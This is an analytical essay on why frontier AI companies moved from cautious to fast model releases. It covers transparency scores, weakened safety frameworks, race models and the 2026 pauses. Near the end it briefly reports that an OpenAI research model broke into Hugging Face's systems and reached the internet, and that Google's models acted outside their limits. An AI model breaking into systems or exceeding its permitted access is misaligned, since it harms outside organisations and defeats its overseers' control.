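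So the two averages do not measure the same thing. The drop in cooperation is still a loss of disclosure, because companies that answered questions in 2024 declined to a year later. The losses were uneven. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost six or fewer. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, gained.

In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their main model could do. Only four tested its risks before release and published the results at launch: OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM and AI21 Labs. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, and three published evidence that their safeguards worked. The researchers suggest that companies publish capability results more often than risk results because good test scores help sell a model, whereas a list of its dangers may invite lawsuits. Stanford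 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

Publishing some form of documentation with a model has nevertheless become almost universal. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a model card. Only 75.2% had sections specifically about safety, and many of those sections were buried in general instructions. Less popular models may well have poorer documentation.

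### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the 2023 promises into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept them. It counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with 13%.

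Some of the individual scores are better evidence of caution than the total. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger named in the commitments, and only they had agreements to share non-public safety information with the US government. Eleven companies published nothing that showed how they protected their weights. Scores were highest for marking AI-generated images and sound, but half the companies generated neither and got full marks automatically.

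A low score may mean that a company disclosed little, since most of the promises did not require it to publish anything. A company can also score high despite poor conduct. OpenAI earned its 83% for a period that included the one-week tests of GPT-4o. Yes-or-no items record whether a company has red-teamers, but not whether it gave them enough time or listened to them.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check. Four more companies joined the original 16 after the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that had published a framework by early 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original 16 had not fully kept their promises.

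The number had not improved by that November, when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese ones. Two of the eight, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no full framework in July 2026. Twelve out of 20 is respectable for a voluntary promise with no penalty, and the 12 include most of the leading American developers. But the promise did not lead companies to adopt a framework if they weren't already working on one.

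The frameworks are often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and seven of the 12 frameworks had no role for internal auditors.

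The researchers worked at SaferAI and took their criteria from its own proposal for managing AI risk. AI companies have also had far less time than airlines to develop such rules. Still, a company that copied the best practice on each point from the 12 documents would have scored 54%, far more than the typical company did.

### How the promises changed

Companies can weaken the promises in their frameworks without changing the number of documents. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

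Google DeepMind defined one danger level partly as AI research progressing at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. A later version of the definition mentioned only "historical rates", which gives outsiders no number to check. In 2023, OpenAI promised to keep enabling external research and government access. In 2025, it made this optional and did not mention this in its list of changes.

The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. If these count as changes too, slightly less than half of all changes were weakenings. Companies were adding commitments while weakening old ones, so the frameworks did not simply shrink. The mix varied greatly by company. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, it weakened 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. Meta's revision that year weakened 11, strengthened 13 and added 57.

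Companies were also less open about the commitments they weakened than about those they strengthened. The explanations they published for their changes did not clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. xAI published no explanation for any of the four revisions Zhu studied.

These figures have two limitations. Each commitment has equal weight, so dropping a promise to pause counts as much as dropping a promise to keep a list. The second limitation is that no second person coded the changes independently, since AI models from Anthropic did the first coding and the checks, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Different models gave different ratings for how openly companies had announced some changes, but they all classified most changes as weakenings.

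### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines written policies with evidence of what companies do. Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. These are the overall grades and three of the areas:

| Company | Overall | Since winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
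|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Same | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | Down from C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | Same | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | Up from D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | Down from D | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | Same | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | Down from D | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | Down from D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | New | F | F | D- |

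Of the eight companies that had been graded before, four received lower grades and only Meta received a higher one. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had expressed support for a joint pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could check. This support did not require any company to pause before its competitors agreed to do so.

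The grades depend heavily on judgement, because reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute does not publish their individual grades. It also organised the 2023 call for a pause, so it is not neutral about the speed of AI development. The five companies that answered its questionnaire received the five highest grades, perhaps because careful companies cooperate more, or because cooperating helps a company's grade. The evidence predates OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delays later in 2026, so the grades in a newer edition might differ.

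### Caution that leaves no record

These measures all poorly capture the most cautious decision a developer can make, which is to release nothing. The Transparency Index covers only companies that released a model in the year it studied, so it would leave out a developer that finished a strong model and kept it back all year. In 2022, Google would have scored poorly for disclosing little about LaMDA, and Anthropic would have received no credit for holding back the first version of Claude.

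Nobody can calculate what share of their finished models companies release without knowing how many they finish. If two companies each launched five models in a year, but one withheld none and the other withheld ten, their public records would look the same. This is a practical problem, since unreleased models were reported at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026.

### What spread, what weakened and what depends on the company

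The clearest change was the spread of written frameworks. No leading developer had one in mid-2023, and 12 companies did less than two years later. Outside testing has also become more common since OpenAI negotiated with four partners over GPT-2, and government institutes have tested several companies' models since 2024. Outside testing is still far from universal, though, and it can be brief, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which outsiders had a week to test.

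Misuse filters have spread among companies that host their own models. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had filters aimed specifically at biological weapons. Their effectiveness is harder to establish because so few companies publish evidence of it.

Developers became less willing to delay releases, at least until 2026. Companies launched models at shorter intervals, and four leading developers backed away from promises to pause unilaterally. The delays of 2026 only partly reversed this. Public disclosure probably declined too, though by less than the 17-point fall in the Transparency Index suggests.

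How promptly safety reports appear depends more on the company than on the year. The Transparency Index shows the same pattern for disclosure in general. Its 2025 scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, and that 81-point gap is almost five times the change in the average score from the year before.

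## Why the norms changed

Developers, critics and former employees have explained the move from caution to speed in at least seven ways. Most are vague enough to fit almost any outcome, so it helps to decide in advance what evidence would count against each one.

| Explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Competition: companies released sooner because rivals did | They sped up before any rival moved, or held back more as competition grew |
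| Money: they needed revenue and investment | They held back products that would have sold well |
| Missing harms: the misuse they feared in 2019 did not appear | They tightened access after a release that did little harm |
| Iterative deployment: they came to believe that early release is safer | Companies that did not hold this belief sped up too |
| Government: they took their cue from officials | They hurried while governments asked for caution, or waited while governments asked for speed |
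| Staff: the cautious employees left | Releases sped up before those employees left |
| Open-weight substitutes: withholding a model became pointless once people could download a similar one | Companies withheld products that others already offered |

Several of these seven explanations could be true at once, or different ones could be true of different companies. Only the competition explanation has a well-developed mathematical theory behind it, and part of that theory predates ChatGPT by nine years.

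### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much it minds losing. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

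Suppose Team A has a capability of 1.5 and Team B has 1.2, both know these numbers, and enmity is 1. With full precautions, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.2, so A would win safely. But B gets nothing from losing, so it cuts its safety to 0.6, which raises its score to 0.6. A responds by cutting its safety to 0.8, which raises its score to 0.7. This continues until A's safety has fallen to 0.3 and its score is 1.2. B could then match A only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it has nothing to gain by going further. A still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

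When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here A leads by 0.3 and enmity is 1, so A's safety is 0.3. If A led by 0.9, the chance of disaster would be 10%. If A still led by 0.3 but enmity were 0.5, A could keep its safety at 0.6, because B would get something from A's success and would rather accept that than gamble.

These are the average chances of disaster that the paper's formulas give when capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1:

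| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The top row shows most simply why extra teams are dangerous. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it suffers a loss from the cut only if it wins. With two teams, each wins half the time, and at these settings the expected loss is just large enough to deter any cut. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the expected loss is smaller while the gain stays the same, and every team ends up with a safety level of 0.4.

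Knowing their own strength or their rivals' positions makes teams more dangerous because they can tell when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead.

Neither result always holds. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck, so that the highest score does not always win. In their model of two states developing a dangerous military technology, the race is safer when each state knows the other's capability as well as its own, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. The exception is when even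 a small lead is nearly decisive.

ChatGPT showed Google that a rival was at least as far along, which is the kind of information that increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the model describes a single race with one prize, whereas Google could come second with a chatbot and still sell it. The model shows how companies can end up with less safety than any of them wants, but it can't be used to measure how much safety Google or any other company gave up.

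*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such a race. In the experiment, 338 participants played in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful with a 90% limit than with a 60% limit, but they found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

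In analyses the researchers had not planned, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. So the experiment offers a plausible explanation for Google's behaviour after ChatGPT, but not strong evidence for it.

### When companies can afford to be careful

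In July 2019, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, three of its staff asked how companies might avoid such a race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe caution as a collective action problem. Every company may prefer a world in which all of them are careful, yet each may rush because it expects the others to. A company's results depend on what its rival does:

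| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | a | b |
| Company rushes | c | d |

If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it should be careful when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

With invented values of a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, rushing is better by one point whatever the rival does, so trust makes no difference. If a, the shared benefit of caution, rises to 5, being careful is the better choice as long as the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too.

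The formula yields five conditions that make cooperation easier. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) illustrates some of them with other industries:

- Companies trust each other to be careful (a high p).
- They gain a lot if all of them are careful (a high a).
- A company loses little by being the only careful one (b is not too low). When the EU required lead-free solder in electronics, a manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that did not, because the other could not sell there.
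- A company gains little by being the only careless one (a low c). A maker of USB connectors that ignores the standard ends up with plugs that don't fit.
- Everyone suffers if all are careless (a low d). After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up and paid for its own inspection body.

Drug companies also gain from being first, but Askell and colleagues argued that regulation, lawsuits and customers keep them from racing to the bottom on safety by penalizing unsafe products. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers cannot easily judge a product's safety and much of the harm may fall on other people. They also thought cooperation would be harder when the leading companies were closely matched.

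They assume that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, but accept that late entrants do better in many markets. Anthropic's history is a reason to take the second point seriously. Anthropic let OpenAI launch the first popular chatbot, yet by September 2026 Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

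Information plays a different role here than in the 2013 model. Knowing how far a rival has progressed can make a race more dangerous, while knowing what precautions a rival takes can make caution easier. In late 2022 the companies mostly knew about their rivals' progress rather than their precautions. Everyone could see what ChatGPT could do, but Anthropic had not told the public that it was holding back Claude.

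### What changed within weeks of ChatGPT

The best evidence that competition changed the norms comes from Google. Its review council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, management declared a code red in December 2022, and the company announced Bard on 6 February 2023. No government had asked Google to hurry. Departures of cautious staff don't explain the change either. Google kept withholding its chatbot for two years after Timnit Gebru left, and Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who left prominently in 2021, had wanted to release it.

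Google's financial interests explain its change only in combination with competition. Chatbots threatened its search advertising both before and after November 2022. But once people could get a chatbot from OpenAI, Google could no longer protect that advertising by withholding its own chatbot.

Competition with ChatGPT cannot explain why OpenAI released ChatGPT, or why Microsoft's chief executive was already pushing AI into every product in the summer of 2022. But OpenAI was watching other rivals. Some of its staff had wanted to release DALL-E 2 because others were catching up, and in October 2022 Sam Altman wanted to publish a small language model before Stability AI did. Since Stability AI published its models' weights, Altman's wish to publish first is also some evidence for the explanation based on open-weight substitutes.

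OpenAI had already credited iterative deployment when it opened DALL-E 2 to everyone in September 2022, so it did not invent the approach afterward to excuse ChatGPT. Its belief in the approach was probably sincere and helps explain why it was willing to release an imperfect chatbot, but not why the team had to finish over Thanksgiving. Nor does it explain the change at Google, whose head of AI was still telling staff in December that the company had to move conservatively.

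The lack of harm from early models does not easily explain why companies became less cautious about releases. GPT-2 did little visible harm, yet OpenAI then withheld GPT-3's weights and vetted its customers. GPT-3 was far more capable, so OpenAI may have relaxed about models like GPT-2 while worrying about stronger ones. If so, the lack of harm from GPT-2 cannot explain why companies later released those stronger models faster.

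Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in the week GPT-4o launched, too late for their departures to explain its rushed tests. Leike complained that OpenAI had already been putting products ahead of safety. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI much earlier, which may have made ChatGPT's quick launch easier. But OpenAI also did its six months of safety work on GPT-4 after they had left.

Governments had a clearer influence on companies' written commitments than on how fast they launched. Companies promised to test their models when the White House and the British government asked them to in 2023. But OpenAI still squeezed GPT-4o's main safety tests into a week, eight months before Donald Trump returned to office.

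The timing is much less helpful in explaining the changes in 2025, because DeepSeek published R1 on the day Trump took office. Either event, or both, could have encouraged the short tests and missing reports that spring. OpenAI's statements suggest it was reacting to rivals. Altman was responding to R1 when he promised to bring releases forward, and the exception OpenAI added to its safety framework in April applied if another developer released a dangerous model without similar protections.

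### Same pressure, different conduct

Competition alone did not determine how companies released AI, because companies facing the same rivals behaved differently. In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report, and eight days later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with special safeguards against biological weapons. OpenAI also kept Voice Engine from most of the public while other companies were selling voice cloning, which is evidence against the substitution argument too.

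OpenAI's own record varied too. It gave GPT-4 about six months of testing and safety work but did GPT-4o's main danger tests in a week. The company had the same chief executive both times and still believed in iterative deployment, but its competition had changed. No competitor sold anything as good as GPT-4 when OpenAI finished it, whereas OpenAI had much closer rivals by the time it released GPT-4o in May 2024. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this pattern, in which a leader gives up precautions as its lead shrinks. But this is only one pair of cases, and the two testing periods are not strictly comparable.

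*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026), which appeared online in November 2026, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents, including company policies, executives' statements, journalism and academic work. For each company, Frimpong looked for evidence of five things: what ethics oversight existed, whether it could affect a launch, how much competitive pressure there was, whether staff could get a concern reviewed, and whether the oversight kept its influence.

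Frimpong concluded that the visible oversight at all four companies had less authority than its prominence suggested, and called this "ethics suppression". It differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts principles mainly for show, because the reviewers may be sincere and well funded but still unable to stop anything. Google's review of Bard fits this description, since the head of the reviewers said they were not meant to rule on the launch.

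The study's design cannot show that competition caused the loss of authority. Frimpong deliberately chose companies with strong competition and public controversies, so the study has no company under light pressure for comparison, and none whose reviewers clearly kept their power. Much of the evidence on Google concerns departures and reorganisations between 2019 and 2021, when the company was still withholding its chatbot. If its ethics staff had already lost influence by then, pressure from ChatGPT was not the reason. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but counted that case as support too, arguing that even a mature system is exposed to pressure. Because both conflict and its absence are treated as support, the cases barely test the explanation.

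Frimpong acknowledges that a single researcher did all the coding and used no interviews or internal records. The study is more useful for its proposals, which include minimum testing periods and reviewers with the power to delay a launch. Both measures would have mattered for GPT-4o, whatever caused its rushed launch.

### Why companies held back in 2026

Competition alone does not explain what AI companies did in 2026. Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn, and Chinese developers were publishing strong open-weight models. Yet Anthropic restricted Mythos, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and both companies delayed some training. Competition may still have put companies that waited at a disadvantage, but something else must have reduced that disadvantage or made it seem worth accepting.

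*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers one way to think about why the norms changed. It models three companies racing through a period in which AI increasingly does AI research. A company that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the commercial prize, but the others share the extra danger. In the model, the racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits all three best, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%. If only one company slows to that pace, the others slow only part of the way, and the danger falls much less.

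Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then chose the strength of competition that would make companies race that fast. Gan therefore assumes that competition accounts for the speed left over after other causes, so the model can't be used to prove that it does. The model does help explain why the companies' delays in 2026 were short. Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster. They can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high enough, so caution could return without any drop in competition.

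The dates fit that idea fairly well. OpenAI disclosed its first pause in August, the month after its research model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and named the break-in as a reason. It paused again in September after another model reached the internet. But Basu cites a New York Times report that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers, and that executives had dismissed those concerns. If the report is right, insiders' warnings may not have been enough, and the company acted only after the danger had become impossible to overlook.

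Visible danger explains other cases less well. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, before the summer's incidents, though it already knew the model had found thousands of software flaws. Google's models also acted outside their limits that summer, but Google kept launching new ones. Perhaps companies respond mainly when their own model has harmed someone outside the company.

That would also be consistent with a fear of lawsuits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition is driving a race to the bottom on catastrophic risk, and that compulsory insurance could counter it because insurers would require minimum precautions. Unlike AI companies, insurers do not have to choose between safety research and faster products. OpenAI had an obvious reason to think about liability after Hugging Face. It did not give liability as a reason for its pauses, but companies seldom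 disclose such worries. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes because, as Askell and colleagues point out, a company cannot pay for damage beyond its means.

Washington mostly pushed toward faster release. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled the May signing of an order on AI security because he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China. Under the order he signed in June, the government asks for a month's access to advanced models before release, instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government's recall of Claude Fable 5 ten days later did make a hasty launch politically risky and may have encouraged caution in the autumn, but it cannot explain the restriction of Mythos, which came two months before the order.

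On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on controls and audits that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. OpenAI had confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before, and its first pause had already ended. The accord has no penalties and, as Gan notes, no limit on speed. In Gan's model, even requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, because the companies would keep racing.

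The companies still needed money. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make the delay less of a sacrifice.

Companies were also releasing models more often, so they lost less business by cancelling any one release. When Google withheld LaMDA in 2021 and 2022, it had no public chatbot. When OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and Anthropic had other models on sale while it restricted Mythos. Visible danger best explains the timing of OpenAI's pause, but the pause was probably commercially feasible because OpenAI had a steady supply of other models. If that is right, companies will find it much harder to hold back a whole generation of models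 than a single one.

### Was there ever a norm of caution?

There may never have been a consensus for caution that could break down after ChatGPT. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held models back for its own reasons. CSET found no firm agreement on publishing norms in 2019, EleutherAI and Stability AI openly favoured release, and in 2022 OpenAI wrote that it was not telling other developers to copy its approach. If there was no consensus, Google simply changed its product strategy in December 2022, and it is a mistake to look for what destroyed the norm.

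This is right about the field as a whole, but a norm can exist within a small group if its members expect certain conduct of one another. At the few large companies that ran models on their own servers, what people felt obliged to justify changed. Google's engineers once had to argue for releasing a chatbot, but by December 2022 its leaders had to argue for waiting. When Altman called Google's plan to "recalibrate" its appetite for risk disappointing, he evidently expected readers to agree that an AI company should not take more risks to catch up. His complaint would have made little sense if caution had been only a matter of each company's own preference.

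A norm shared by only three or four companies is easily broken, which may be why a single popular product had such a large effect on release norms. By 2025, more companies shared the expectation that developers publish a system card, and that expectation persisted after xAI launched Grok 4 without one.
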